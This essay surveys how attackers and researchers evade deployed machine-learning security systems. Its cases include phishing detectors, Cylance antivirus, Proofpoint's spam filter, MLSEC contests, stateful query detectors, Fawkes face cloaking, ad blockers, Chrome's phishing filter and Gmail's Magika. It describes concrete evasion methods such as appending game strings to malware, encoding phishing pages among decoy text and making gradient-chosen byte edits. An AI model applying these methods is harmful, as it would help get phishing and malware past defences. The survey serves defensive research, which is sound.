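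Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, objected that people who don't know they are judging phishing may give unreliable answers, and that the earlier study had no ordinary phishing pages for comparison. They recruited 470 people, told them the study was about phishing, and asked them to judge 15 screenshots each, seven of which showed genuine pages. For half of the participants, the other eight showed ordinary phishing pages. For the rest, four showed phishing pages that the researchers had altered, and four showed pages that real phishers had made, taken from the 100 pages in the July 2022 study. Of those 100, 28 imitated suitable brands.

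To make the altered pages, the team first trained a detector that caught 98% of phishing pages and wrongly flagged 4% of genuine ones. They then changed phishing pages in four ways and kept versions that the detector missed:

- a row of small images at the foot of the page
- spelling mistakes in the text
- a password box that displayed the password
- a new background image

Three of these changes left the pages about as deceptive as ordinary phishing pages. People recognized pages with spelling mistakes as phishing more often, even though a new background changes far more of what a visitor sees. People who said they often visited a brand's website were worse at spotting fakes of it, perhaps because they were overconfident.

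Participants recognized the real phishers' evasive pages more easily than ordinary phishing pages. This suggests that simple evasion makes phishing pages deceive fewer people, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because the two kinds of page came from different phishers and the evasive ones may just have been less skilfully made. Both kinds would probably deceive more people in everyday use, since all the participants were looking out for phishing.

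In principle, an optimized change could spare phishers this trade-off. *Attacking logo-based phishing detectors with adversarial perturbations* (2023) presents an attack that slightly alters logos, and reports a test of the altered logos on about 250 people. Draganovic and colleagues describe the changes as imperceptible, but point out that participants compared only logos, which are a small part of a page. People who find the logo convincing may still notice that the rest of the page looks wrong.

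### Six thousand failures

Many visual detectors rely on logos. Such a detector takes a screenshot of the page, finds the logo and compares it with a reference list of logos from brands that phishers often imitate. If the logo matches a brand but the page's web address doesn't belong to that brand, the detector reports phishing. If it finds no match, it treats the page as legitimate, because otherwise it would flag every small business missing from the list. A phisher can therefore evade the comparison by leaving out the logo.

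Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, tested visual detectors on real phishing pages. They started with 15.7 million web addresses collected from July 2021 to July 2023 by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, which pools reports from security companies, banks and internet providers. About 6.1 million of the pages were still reachable. The team removed error pages, grouped similar screenshots and took at most 1,000 pages from each group, so that a few heavily copied designs wouldn't dominate. This left 451,514 pages, some from before 2022, imitating 270 brands.

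Researchers ran seven published systems on these pages, giving each the same information about brands to make the comparison fair. PhishZoo detected the most phishing pages, 78.25%, but it also flagged 93.2% of genuine pages and identified the right brand only 12.78% of the time. The other systems did much worse than their developers had reported on smaller, curated datasets.

Ji and colleagues examined 6,000 of the failures by hand and found three main causes. Some pages disrupted a step in the detector's procedure, for example by having no login form. Others resembled harmless logos or pages closely enough that the network represented them similarly. The rest used simple changes, such as removing the logo or altering its colours. One fake Facebook login page wrote the company's name in capitals and a different typeface, much like the restyled names that were the most common trick in the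 July 2022 sample.

Ji and colleagues describe these as ways in which attackers bypass detectors, but we can't infer a phisher's intent from a detector's failure. Most of these phishers had probably never encountered the seven research systems. A fake page may lack a logo because its maker was careless or wanted to evade a different filter. Resemblance to harmless pages is even harder to interpret, because an optimized attack might aim for it, but a phisher could also achieve it by accident or by copying. The 6,000 failures are therefore good evidence of which simple changes defeat these detectors, but weaker evidence of how often phishers make them on purpose.

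The team then altered logos from 110 popular websites, both with visible edits and with perturbations computed from the models' gradients. Both seriously weakened the logo-based detectors, and perturbations computed on one model also worked against others. Systems that compare whole screenshots still detected the phishing pages, but often named the wrong brand. Optimized perturbations would thus have worked for attackers, but so would visible edits, which require no access to a model. Ji and colleagues recommend that detectors read the text on a page as well as compare images, and that they scale or denoise images to weaken perturbations.

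### Showing the logo late

*I can't recognize (yet)*, a 2026 follow-up by Yuan, Rado and colleagues, describes an attack that delays the logo but leaves it intact. PhishIntention, one of the systems Ji and colleagues tested, takes its screenshot after two seconds, while an average page needs 7.2 seconds to load. A phisher can therefore make the logo appear slowly, either from top to bottom or from coarse blocks to a sharp image, so that the detector makes its comparison before the visitor sees the whole logo. The team reviewed 24 earlier papers on visual phishing detection and found none that had tested such an attack.

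Researchers made 880 altered pages from real phishing pages that PhishIntention had caught. When only a quarter of the logo was visible at the time of the screenshot, PhishIntention's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%. The rate for Phishpedia, a similar system, also fell to 0%, while PhishLLM, a newer detector, caught 30%. In a study, 247 people generally noticed something odd when parts of a page took more than three seconds to load, but they still trusted 70% of the altered pages.

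This was a demonstration, and the team doesn't report how many phishers delay their logos deliberately. Researchers who had worked with a security company told the team that the company has similar problems with live pages, but slow loading could cause those problems even if the phishers aren't trying to evade detection.

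## How far did probing and copying a deployed model get an attacker?

The phishers of July 2022 never saw the detector's scores, so they could learn little from it. Some other products have revealed much more. In 2019, two groups of security testers each worked out how a commercial product scored its inputs, then wrote inputs to exploit that scoring. Neither group had to compute the gradient of the model it was attacking.

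### Strings from a video game

Cylance, then part of BlackBerry, sold antivirus software that used a neural network to separate malicious program files from harmless ones. The network ran on the customer's computer, so anyone who bought the software also got an encrypted copy of the model. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how testers at Skylight Cyber, an Australian security firm, reverse-engineered the software. The testers said they weren't specialists in machine learning.

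The testers first switched on detailed logging, which recorded a score for each file from −1,000 (malicious) to 1,000 (harmless). A slightly changed copy of Mimikatz, a tool for stealing Windows passwords, scored −852. The testers then wrote a small program that called Cylance's scoring code directly, which let them score any file locally as often as they liked.

Next, the testers traced how the software scored a file. It measured 7,000 features, many of which depended on the file's text strings, and combined them into one number by multiplying through three matrices in turn. A separate list of a few dozen trusted programs could override the result. The testers guessed that Cylance had added this list to correct the model's mistakes. One entry was named after an online game, which they later revealed was *Rocket League*.

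To match that entry, the testers would have had to change thousands of features of a malicious file, so they dropped the idea. But they suspected that Cylance had also retrained its main model to accept the game, and that the game's strings might now improve the score of any file. They bought the game, copied about 5 MB of strings from it and added them to the end of Mimikatz. The score rose from −852 to 999. MITRE ATLAS attributes the bypass to the list of exceptions overriding the main model, but in Skylight's own account the strings changed the main model's score.

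Skylight had the model's matrices, so someone with the right training could have computed a gradient from them to find which of the 7,000 features to change. But Cylance's software stored only hashes of the strings it looked for, so the attacker would still have needed real strings that matched. The game supplied many of these. Skylight later compared the game's strings with the stored hashes and cut the addition to 60 KB.

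Estimates of how often the trick worked vary widely. Skylight reported success with all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 and with 88.54% of a larger set of 384 malicious files, after adding the strings more than once. SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* gives "over 83%" for the larger set. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), an official vulnerability notice, gives the reported rate as about 85% and adds that Cylance's internal tests found 50%. The notice doesn't describe Cylance's test files, so the lower figure may reflect a different sample. Even at 50%, an attacker with a few pieces of malware would soon find one that worked, and the notice describes the required effort as low.

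Cylance replied that the attack was not a "universal bypass" and affected one component of the product in certain circumstances. Skylight had anticipated part of this objection by running some of the altered programs on machines protected by Cylance, where nothing stopped them. Cylance released a fix three days after Skylight published. The company added checks for tampering, changed the model so that a few features couldn't dominate the score, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center thought the remaining features almost certainly allowed other attacks. In September 2019 Skylight reported that the original trick still worked on the home edition.

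### A copy of Proofpoint's spam filter

The second group had no access to the model. Proofpoint sells a filter that checks companies' incoming email, and in 2019 the filter wrote its scores into each message's headers, the technical lines that mail programs usually hide. Will Pearce and Nick Landers used those scores to build a surrogate model. They presented the attack at the DerbyCon security conference and released their code and data. *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019) describes these as a way to create "a copy-cat model for abuse".

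A sender doesn't normally see the scores that a recipient's filter adds to a message's headers. But if a company's filter passes on mail for an address that doesn't exist, the next server may return the message to the sender with the scores still attached. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) lists these returned messages among the conditions for the attack.

Pearce and Landers sent many emails through the filter and collected the scores. They chose a score that ran from 1 to 999, with higher numbers for safer mail, and trained a neural network to predict it from the words in a message, ignoring their order. They then searched the network for the words that affected its prediction most. According to MITRE ATLAS, "calculation", "asset" and "tyson" were associated with good scores, and "software", "99" and "unsub" with bad ones. They used what they had learned to write malicious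 emails that scored well on the real filter.

This is effectively optimization because the two testers searched using a model's scores instead of guessing, even though they never had the real filter's gradient. If the surrogate's predictions stay close to the filter's scores as the words change, each word affects both models by roughly the same amount, and a list of the effects on the surrogate estimates the filter's gradient. MITRE ATLAS records only that the testers found the influential messages "algorithmically", so they may have used the surrogate's gradient or simply scored many candidates.

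The leaked scores made this much easier than Lowd and Meek's good-word attacks, which got only one bit of information from each test message (blocked or not), while a score from 1 to 999 can carry almost ten bits. But a surrogate can predict scores well using words that don't affect the real filter's score. "Unsub" might be associated with bad scores because it appears in bulk mail that the filter detects by other signs, in which case removing the word would barely improve the score. Pearce and Landers therefore had to check their emails against the real filter.

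NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, confirms that an attacker could obtain "preferable scores" this way but gives no success rate. Proofpoint disputed how useful such scores were, saying that the copied score was an interim result that the product didn't use directly to block spam, and that the engine behind it played no part in detecting viruses. The company also updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers used a second engine that adjusted its scoring for each recipient. Proofpoint rated the severity low, at 3.7 out of 10, and advised customers to reject mail to nonexistent addresses. They could also remove the scores from the headers, which Proofpoint said would not make the filter less effective.

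Proofpoint's objection matters because an email with a better score may still be blocked. The evidence supports the conclusion that two people with no inside access copied part of a commercial filter well enough to influence its scores. MITRE ATLAS goes further than that evidence by describing the attack as bypassing the protection system.

### The winners submitted last

A 2021 contest called MLSEC gives a better idea of what skilled people do when they can see a detector's scores. Microsoft announced it in *Attack AI systems in Machine Learning Evasion Competition* (2021), and it ran from 6 August to 17 September. In one track, contestants had to get ten invented phishing pages past seven detectors that the security company CUJO AI had built for the contest.

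CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) describes a contest in which nine entrants modified ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors. Entrants could change a page's HTML but not its appearance, which the organizers checked by comparing screenshots. They scored one point for each detector that gave a page a phishing probability below 0.1, up to a maximum of 70. Ties went to the entrant who had sent fewer queries, and testing all ten pages on all seven detectors took 70 queries.

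| Place | Points | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Kaspersky) | 70 | 320 |
| 2 | 70 | 343 |
| 3 (Ryan Reeves) | 70 | 608 |
| 4 | 70 | 9,982 |
| 5 | 48 | 301 |
| 9 | 3 | 110,222 |

The winners were data scientists who worked on phishing detection at the security company Kaspersky. They considered training surrogates of the seven detectors, but another entrant already had full marks with 343 queries and training a surrogate would have taken far more, so they probed by hand. They noticed that the detectors responded too quickly to be displaying the pages, which suggested that the models used only the raw HTML. The last three detectors often gave identical scores, so the team tested ideas on one of them to save queries.

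Their first attempt, a large block of hidden Wikipedia text, got past only three detectors. They then encoded each phishing page as numbers, with a short script to restore it in the visitor's browser, but the last three detectors still caught the pages. To test whether the script was triggering the detectors, they submitted a page containing only the script. The scores were low, from 0.074 to 0.19, so they guessed that the detectors were reacting to an unusual mix of characters instead. Hiding the encoded pages among Bible verses got nine of the ten past all seven detectors. The tenth page was too large until they switched to a more compact encoding in the last hours of the contest.

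In their first write-up, the winners said that they "did not employ any adversarial ML techniques per se". This is true in that they computed no gradients and automated no search. But they used the scores from each change to choose the next one, which goes well beyond adding harmless text without feedback.

Reeves, in third place, also relied on experience. He tested the home pages of popular websites until he found one, Adobe's, that all seven detectors accepted, and then worked the encoded phishing pages into it. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that he was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last. The winners ranked above him because they used 288 fewer queries, but a criminal with a page to put online would probably prefer the earlier solution. The winners also knew from the leaderboard that a full solution was possible with 343 queries, which Reeves could not have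 known when he started.

Kaspersky's other team used gradients in a separate malware track. It trained a neural network on a public dataset of program files, used gradient steps to find changes that made malicious files look harmless, and added data to the files to produce those changes. The altered files fooled other models the team had trained on the same data, but only one of the six contest models, which was so poor that almost any change fooled it. The team suspected that the other five ignored the features it had changed or discarded data added to the end of a file. It did better after studying which features mattered and copying parts of a harmless Windows file, but some of its altered malware no longer behaved correctly in the contest's tests, and the team finished sixth.

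### Harder detectors and an automated search

For the 2022 contest, CUJO AI trained new detectors with the previous year's tricks in mind. Some examined the structure that a browser builds from a page's HTML, so encoding the page hid less. Gao, Ampel and Samtani (2024) report in *Evading Anti-Phishing Models* that the approach that won full marks in 2021 scored only 20 out of 80 points in 2022.

Gao and colleagues then placed the phishing page visually on top of a harmless one, so that the detector processed both but a visitor saw only the phishing page. They tested content from ten harmless websites with one phishing page, and only Pinterest's got it past all eight detectors. When they used Pinterest's content with all ten phishing pages, 67 of the 80 scores fell below the threshold. But four of the pages no longer looked exactly like the originals, so the team earned 46 points and came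 third. A few manual changes had beaten many of the new detectors, even though retraining had defeated a particular earlier trick.

The organizers no longer limited queries or counted them in the ranking. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2022* (2022) reports 78,214 requests in the phishing track, where the winner, Biagio Montaruli, did not send the most. The winner of the separate face recognition track sent more requests than anyone else in that track.

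In *Raze to the Ground*, Montaruli, Demetrio and colleagues (2023) later automated attacks on phishing detectors that read HTML. They first studied the features that published detectors commonly use, such as how many of a page's links lead to its own site compared with how many lead elsewhere. They then designed 14 new kinds of change that affect these features without altering how the page looks or works. An automated search tried combinations of these changes, guided by the detector's score. The search didn't use gradients, because steps such as counting links may not have them. With 30 queries, it defeated all the detectors the team tested.

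The search clearly helped. In an earlier study of the same detectors, simple changes made without consulting the detector sometimes made a phishing page look more suspicious. But the 30 queries don't include the work a person did beforehand to analyze the features and design the changes. The attack also needs a numerical score, and the detectors came from academic research. Kaspersky's contestants said that real products don't rely on HTML alone.

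### What a query count leaves out

Researchers usually measure the effort of a black-box attack by the number of queries. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human work. In the MLSEC competition, most of the effort was human work. CUJO AI's own testers, who knew something about the system, needed about 5,000 queries and judged that a full solution took a few days of intense work. One entrant sent 110,222 queries and got three points.

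Some queries are also riskier for an attacker than others. An attacker whose picture is rejected on a live platform may lose an account, while a rejected page in a contest only uses up a query. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) therefore counted flagged queries, those the classifier identifies as bad, separately from the total. They found that existing attacks that see only the model's decisions made many flagged queries, and they designed new attacks that made 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer.

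That may still be too many. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique of research on evasion, argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are plenty to alert defenders. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) points out that the stealthy attacks could also send millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, and that these use up an attacker's resources too.

Results on a researcher's own model can make probing look easier than it is. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* (Wu et al., 2025) reports that attacks with success rates above 95% in recent papers work less well on real cloud services. Large platforms add further obstacles. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers. The first layers are meant to stop attacks that depend on volume, including repeated queries, and deep learning matters most in the last layer, which few events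 reach. The system combines results from several layers and doesn't respond immediately, so an attacker whose post disappears has little idea which part of the system removed it.

### Detecting the queries themselves

Some defenders try to detect the probing before it succeeds. An automated attack that relies only on the model's output labels can take tens of thousands of queries, most of them slight variations on one image. A stateful detector records recent queries and raises an alarm when too many are alike. The first such systems compared queries only within an account, so an attacker could evade them by spreading queries across several accounts. Blacklight, a later system, hashes small pieces of every image and compares the hashes across all accounts.

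But honest users also send similar images. Successive frames from a security camera, for example, may be almost identical. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) shows that a looser standard of similarity helps such detectors catch more attacks but also makes them flag more honest users.

Adaptive attackers have repeatedly beaten stateful detectors. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng (2023) first used queries to learn how a detector judged similarity, then adjusted the attack to avoid detection. Success rates against recent detectors rose from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), the detector Blacklight detected between 95% and 100% of the runs of earlier attacks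 but no runs of a new, randomized attack.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) adds a second test to reduce false alarms. An attacking program chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the model's scores follow a pattern over time that should be absent from scores for similar camera frames. In the paper's experiments, the combined system detected up to 100% of attacks, compared with 97% for the best earlier systems, and its false-positive rate was at most 6% instead of 42%. It also withstood the adaptive attack that Feng had used.

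A 6% false positive rate is still high for a busy service. If 10 of 10,000 query sequences came from attackers, the system might catch all 10 but also flag about 600 honest ones. A company could investigate those cases, but it could hardly ban every account involved.

These detectors also look for repeated queries, which the testers and contestants in this section mostly didn't send. Skylight ran Cylance's model on its own machine, so Cylance had no queries to inspect. Pearce and Landers needed varied emails to train a useful surrogate, and once they had it, they could search for words without contacting Proofpoint. Kaspersky's winning team sent 320 queries, fewer than five for each combination of page and detector. Withholding the scores would have hindered all of them more than these detectors would have.

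## Did optimized perturbations ever matter outside the laboratory?

The clearest examples of optimized perturbations in everyday use come from people who wanted to hide from face recognition. In January 2020 the New York Times reported that Clearview AI had collected more than 3 billion online photos and trained a model that could recognize millions of people without their consent. That summer, researchers at the University of Chicago released Fawkes, a free program that people can use to slightly alter their photos before posting them.

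### Photographs that mislead a face recognition model

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, rejected earlier ideas such as specially printed glasses and hats because they make the wearer conspicuous and designing them requires full access to the tracking model. Fawkes instead changes the photos that a tracker's model learns from. If a company trains its model on the altered photos, the model should later fail to recognize that person in ordinary photos, such as frames from a street camera. Researchers call this data poisoning because it corrupts a model's training, whereas evasion fools a finished model.

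A face recognition system first runs each photo through a feature extractor, a network that turns the photo into a list of numbers, so that photos of the same person get similar lists. Fawkes picks another person whose features are very unlike the user's and takes a photo of that person as a target. It then searches for a small change to the user's photo, called a cloak, that moves the photo's features close to the target's:

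minimize Dist(Φ(x_T), Φ(x + δ)) over all δ with |δ| < ρ

Here x is the user's photo, δ is the cloak, x_T is the target photo and Φ (phi) is the feature extractor. Dist is the straight-line distance between two lists of features. |δ| measures how different the cloaked photo looks to a person, and ρ (rho) caps that difference at a level the team considered barely detectable. The search takes 1,000 gradient steps for each photo. A cloak is therefore an optimized adversarial example against the feature extractor, although the error that matters to the user occurs later, on a different photo.

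Suppose a photo had only two features, the user's ordinary photos were all near (1, 1), and cloaking moved them to about (9, 9). A tracker who trained a model on the cloaked photos would attach the user's name to (9, 9). A new picture of the user from a street camera, at (1, 1), would be much closer to a stranger at (2, 3) than to (9, 9), so the model would label it with the stranger's name.

Users don't know which feature extractor a tracker will choose, so cloaks computed on one extractor have to work against others. In the team's tests, cloaks gave perfect protection when the user and tracker had the same extractor, and less when they had different ones. Computing the cloaks on extractors trained to resist small perturbations brought protection back to 95% or more. Shan and colleagues also gave 50 cloaked photos of one of the researchers to face recognition services from Microsoft, Amazon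 and Face++, and reported 100% success in preventing the services from recognizing that researcher in uncloaked photos.

Fawkes had nearly 100,000 downloads by 3 August 2020, according to UChicago News' *A new tool to protect yourself against facial recognition software*. In 2021, the university's computer science department put the total at half a million. We don't know how many users posted cloaked photos, or whether a cloak ever stopped a company or a police force from identifying someone.

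Fawkes users were protecting themselves, and Shan and colleagues call them "attackers" only in the technical sense that they try to make someone else's model fail. So Fawkes is not evidence that spammers or phishers compute gradients. But it weakens the explanation that they might not do so because the mathematics is too hard for them. Fawkes users didn't need to know what a gradient was, because researchers had put the whole search for a perturbation into a program that runs on a laptop.

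### Why later models undo the protection

The cloaks may not work for long. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, point out that a user can't change a cloak once a company has copied the photo, while the company can switch to a new model at any time. The company therefore has the advantage that the attacker has in ordinary evasion, where the defender commits to a filter first and the attacker then adapts to it. A cloak has to defeat every future model for as long as the user's face stays much the same.

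The team tested this on more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities in 20 runs, each with a different celebrity as the user. A standard model misidentified users who had cloaked all their online photos 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for unprotected people. The researchers then simulated a company that knew about the cloaking tools by running public photos through them and training the model to give the cloaked and original versions similar features. The retrained model recognized cloaked users as well as it recognized anyone else. A separate model learned to tell cloaked photos from ordinary ones and missed only 0.2% of the cloaked ones.

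A company could defeat Fawkes without knowing about it by waiting for newer face recognition models. The original version worked only against the model it had used to compute its cloaks. An update in April 2021 raised the error rate of a more recent model, Celeb1M, to 100%, but failed against MagFace, which had come out the month before. Early users also couldn't recover by switching to the update. When half of a user's photos had old cloaks and half had new ones, Celeb1M misidentified the user only 6% of the time. In the two-number example, photos with ineffective cloaks stay near (1, 1) with the user's name attached, so the system finds them first.

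A single uncloaked photo online has a similar effect. Shan and colleagues, however, had reported over 80% protection even when half of the tracker's photos were uncloaked, provided the user also set up one fake identity. The difference probably comes in part from how the two teams identified people. Shan's team trained a classifier on all of each person's photos, while Radiya-Dixit's looked for the one labelled photo closest to the new picture, which gives a single uncloaked photo far more influence. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues think their approach is closer to how large systems work, but acknowledge that they used curated photos with the faces already aligned.

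*LowKey* (2021), which presents a rival cloaking tool, objects that Fawkes' tests on commercial services used a gallery (the labelled photos that a system searches) of only 50 images. It adds that police often want a list of suspects, so a system can help them even if its first match is wrong. LowKey's cloaks lasted better than Fawkes'. They worked against every standard model that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tried, including MagFace, and failed only against one that the team had built from CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI.

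The Fawkes developers expected to have to keep up with such changes. By 2021 they were in what UChicago CS called a "cat-and-mouse arms race" with Microsoft's service. Ben Zhao, who leads the laboratory, had told UChicago CS that he expected short-term countermeasures but a lasting role for such tools. An update can protect new photos for a while, but not photos that a company already has. This makes it risky to follow Shawn Shan's suggestion to UChicago News that people with many photos online could improve their protection by posting even more, all cloaked. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worry that someone who would otherwise have posted nothing may end up easier to identify. Emily Wenger, another developer, told The Chicago Maroon, the university's student newspaper, that media coverage had inflated people's expectations.

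Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* recounts that an artist who had come across Fawkes asked the laboratory whether it could do the same for her art. The tools that followed, Glaze and Nightshade, have been downloaded over 8.8 million times, according to the researchers who developed LightShed, a method for getting around them.

### Advertisements that a blocker misses

Unlike Fawkes users, publishers who want to show advertisements to people with ad blockers have a commercial motive, and they have already worked hard to evade the blockers. Most blockers rely on long lists of web addresses and fragments of page code. Facebook has repeatedly evaded the blocker uBlock Origin by making the code that displays the word "Sponsored" increasingly convoluted, as spammers once did with HTML comments.

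Some developers therefore began building perceptual ad blockers, which look for advertisements in the page as the reader sees it. Adblock Plus started a project called Sentinel, which uses a neural network to find advertisements in screenshots. In *AdVersarial*, Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) argue that this would only replace one arms race with another, because publishers could then attack the network with optimized examples. They tested seven detectors, including two networks that imitated Sentinel, and fooled them with a 100% success rate by altering advertisements, their labels or ordinary page content.

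The screenshot detectors were the hardest to attack because a publisher controls only part of what appears in the picture. The team borrowed methods for making printed adversarial objects that work from different angles, and used them to search for changes that would succeed even when the rest of the page varied. They found a single perturbation that could be added to any combination of website and advertisement in their tests and succeeded nearly every time. They also showed that a Facebook user could post an altered image that made the blocker hide someone else's post.

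Gilmer and colleagues had argued that real attackers are seldom restricted to imperceptible changes to a given input. Tramèr and colleagues reply that advertising is an exception. The blocker runs in the reader's browser, so a publisher can download it and study the model. An ad network has to display the advertisement its client has paid for and can't try out others until one gets through. The change also has to escape the reader's notice. Regulators require advertisements to be recognizable, so an honest publisher can't blur the label as the advertisers on Tieba blurred their pictures. An optimized change can hide the label from the software while leaving it clear to people.

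This is a strong argument about what publishers would do if ad blockers came to depend on images, but the attacks were demonstrations. At the time, publishers were rewriting page code, which was enough to get past the blockers most people had.

### Chrome's phishing filter

Google's Chrome browser, which had over a billion users in 2015, gives attackers the same kind of access. It contains a filter that runs on the user's own computer and checks pages for signs of phishing. Liang, Su and colleagues (2016), in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*, extracted the filter's model from Chromium, the open-source version of the browser. They found 2,130 weighted scoring rules. Apart from one constant, each rule depended on up to four features of a page, such as a word or part of its address.

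Google had stored the features only as hashes. The researchers hashed large collections of public text, looked for matches, and recovered 815 of the 1,009 features within about twelve hours. That was enough to reconstruct 84.8% of the rules completely.

The filter adds up the weights of the rules that a page matches to get a total, z, and converts it to a score between 0 and 1:

score = e^z / (1 + e^z)

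A score of 0.5 or more marks the page as suspicious. One rule had a single feature and a weight of 2.52, so removing that feature from a phishing page with a total of 1.0 would lower the total to −1.52 and the score from 0.73 to 0.18. As with the invented spam filter, an attacker can tell from the weights which edit works best. Liang and colleagues removed features with positive weights or added ones with negative weights, and got all 100 of their real phishing pages past the filter. A page with a low score also avoids a second check, since Chrome checks a page with Google's servers only when the local filter marks it as suspicious.

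Lei, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers*, objected that these edits could damage a page's appearance or functions, and that the attack assumed almost complete knowledge of the filter. Google retrained the filter daily, so stolen weights could soon be out of date. The team wrote programs for three attackers: one who knew the rules and weights, one who knew only the rules, and one who saw only the scores. All three succeeded every time, in less than a second per page on average, and the pages looked and worked as before. Up to 81.25% of the altered pages also got past TrafficLight, a commercial Bitdefender product whose workings the team didn't know. The third program searches using scores, without gradients, so its success shows the value of automated feedback more than that of gradients.

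Google later added a neural network that examines a screenshot of the page. Miao, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*, used gradients to attack this network. They first ran Chromium in a debugger and copied the network, about 3 MB, from memory. Google had stored it in a compact format that can classify images but can't compute gradients, so the researchers rebuilt it in one that can.

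The browser shrinks each screenshot to 48 by 48 pixels before the network processes it. Miao and colleagues used the gradient to alter this smaller picture, favouring pixels that affected the network's output but that a person was unlikely to notice. They then used a separate optimization to find a full-size page that would shrink to the altered picture. Finally, they laid the changed pixels over the phishing page as a mostly transparent image that let mouse clicks through to the buttons underneath.

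Once altered, all 135 real phishing pages that the network had detected got past it. Altering each page took an average of 10.7 minutes on a laptop without a graphics processor. Most of that time was spent on the full-size page, and the gradient search took about a minute and a half. In a test, 23 computer science students correctly pointed out a changed area on 34.0% of the altered pages, but they also reported something odd on 33.1% of the unaltered ones.

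Simple defences caught many of these pages. Smoothing the screenshot restored detection for 92 of the 135, and a network retrained on 50 of the altered pages detected the other 85. The attacker could not adapt in either test. The attack ran on a modified copy of Chromium because the ordinary browser doesn't check pages hosted on the researchers' own local server.

Ten minutes of computing per page would hardly deter a phisher, and one skilled person could write the software for many others. But Miao and colleagues didn't compare their method with simple evasion. In July 2022, phishers were already blurring or leaving out logos to get past a different image-based detector. If the same tricks worked on Chrome's network, phishers wouldn't need to rebuild the network to evade it.

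### Thirteen bytes

The best evidence that gradient-based attacks can be the practical choice comes from a study of Gmail published in October 2025, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*. In it, researchers at Google and Google DeepMind attack Magika, a neural network that identifies file types. It isn't practical for Gmail to run its most thorough malware scanners on every attachment. Instead, it first looks for known signatures, then uses Magika to identify the file type, and then sends the file to a scanner that specializes in that type. An attacker who gets Magika to mistake a PDF for something else may therefore avoid the PDF scanner.

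Google had published Magika, including its learned weights, and Gmail was running the same version, so the team had white-box access to a production model. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, taken from the beginning, middle and end. The attack computes the gradient to find which of these bytes affect Magika's output most, tries new values for them, keeps the best change and repeats. The team adapted the attack from a method for attacking language models.

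Changing arbitrary bytes can stop a file from opening, so the researchers then changed only the parts that can be altered without breaking the file, such as comments in a PDF or file names inside a ZIP archive. They tested seven common formats under this restriction. They also tested the case where attackers lack the exact model and have to train substitutes.

| What the attacker has | Bytes changed | Files that Magika misidentifies |
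|---|---|---|
| The exact model, free to change any byte | 5 | 90% |
| The exact model, with the file format preserved | 13 | 90% |
| One substitute, trained from a different random start | 10 | 35% |
| 512 substitutes, against the defended model | 50 | 20% |

These are success rates against Magika alone, and getting malware through Gmail took further steps. Gmail also appears to use the file's extension, so a file ending in ".pdf" goes to the PDF scanner however Magika classifies it. The researchers chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus products didn't detect, altered it to fool older file-type tools as well as Magika, and removed the extension. Gmail delivered it to another of their accounts. The file still opened as a PDF on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, but on some other systems the victim would have to restore the extension first. The demonstration involved one file, and the researchers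 had Gmail's permission.

The team argues that an attacker in this position should prefer gradient-based changes to other kinds. Hiding malware from a specialized scanner takes effort and expertise, whereas fooling Magika takes a standard method and a public model. Two people can also split the work, with one writing the malware and the other, who needn't understand it, making the edits.

This comparison is convincing against rewriting the malware, but less so against cruder ways of confusing Magika. The study concedes that an attacker has no particular reason to change only a few bytes, because nobody inspects a file's bytes by eye. Most common formats have room for more than 1,000 harmless bytes near the start of the file. An attacker could try filling that space with text copied from another kind of file, as the criminals behind TrickBot did with news stories. Even the defended version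 of Magika makes mistakes when enough bytes change at random. The figure of 13 bytes is therefore better evidence of how fragile the model was than of how much effort the gradient saves.

Several obvious defences failed. Keeping a retrained version of Magika private helped only until the attacker trained more substitute models and looked for changes that fooled all of them. Training the private model on altered files made it more robust, but its accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97% when the training covered changes of 10 bytes, and to below 90% when it covered 15. The team finally borrowed a step from AES, a standard encryption method. The system scrambles each 16-byte block of a file with a secret key before passing it to the model, which is trained to classify the scrambled data. An attacker without the key can't predict how an edit will change the model's input. One round of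 scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file and reduces accuracy only slightly, while full encryption would have made the data too hard to learn from.

Google has put this version of Magika into Gmail. It doesn't protect against someone who obtains the key or can query the production system at length, but the published copy no longer gives an attacker much advantage.

### When the calculation pays

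In the attacks on ad blockers, Chrome and Gmail, the attacker could study the model offline. Companies had released these models, either because they had to run on users' computers or because the companies wanted to share them. The scores that Proofpoint leaked helped attackers in a similar way, but the phishers of July 2022 had nothing comparable. Fawkes users also had to rely on surrogate models, and their protection failed when the cloaks didn't transfer to a newer model.

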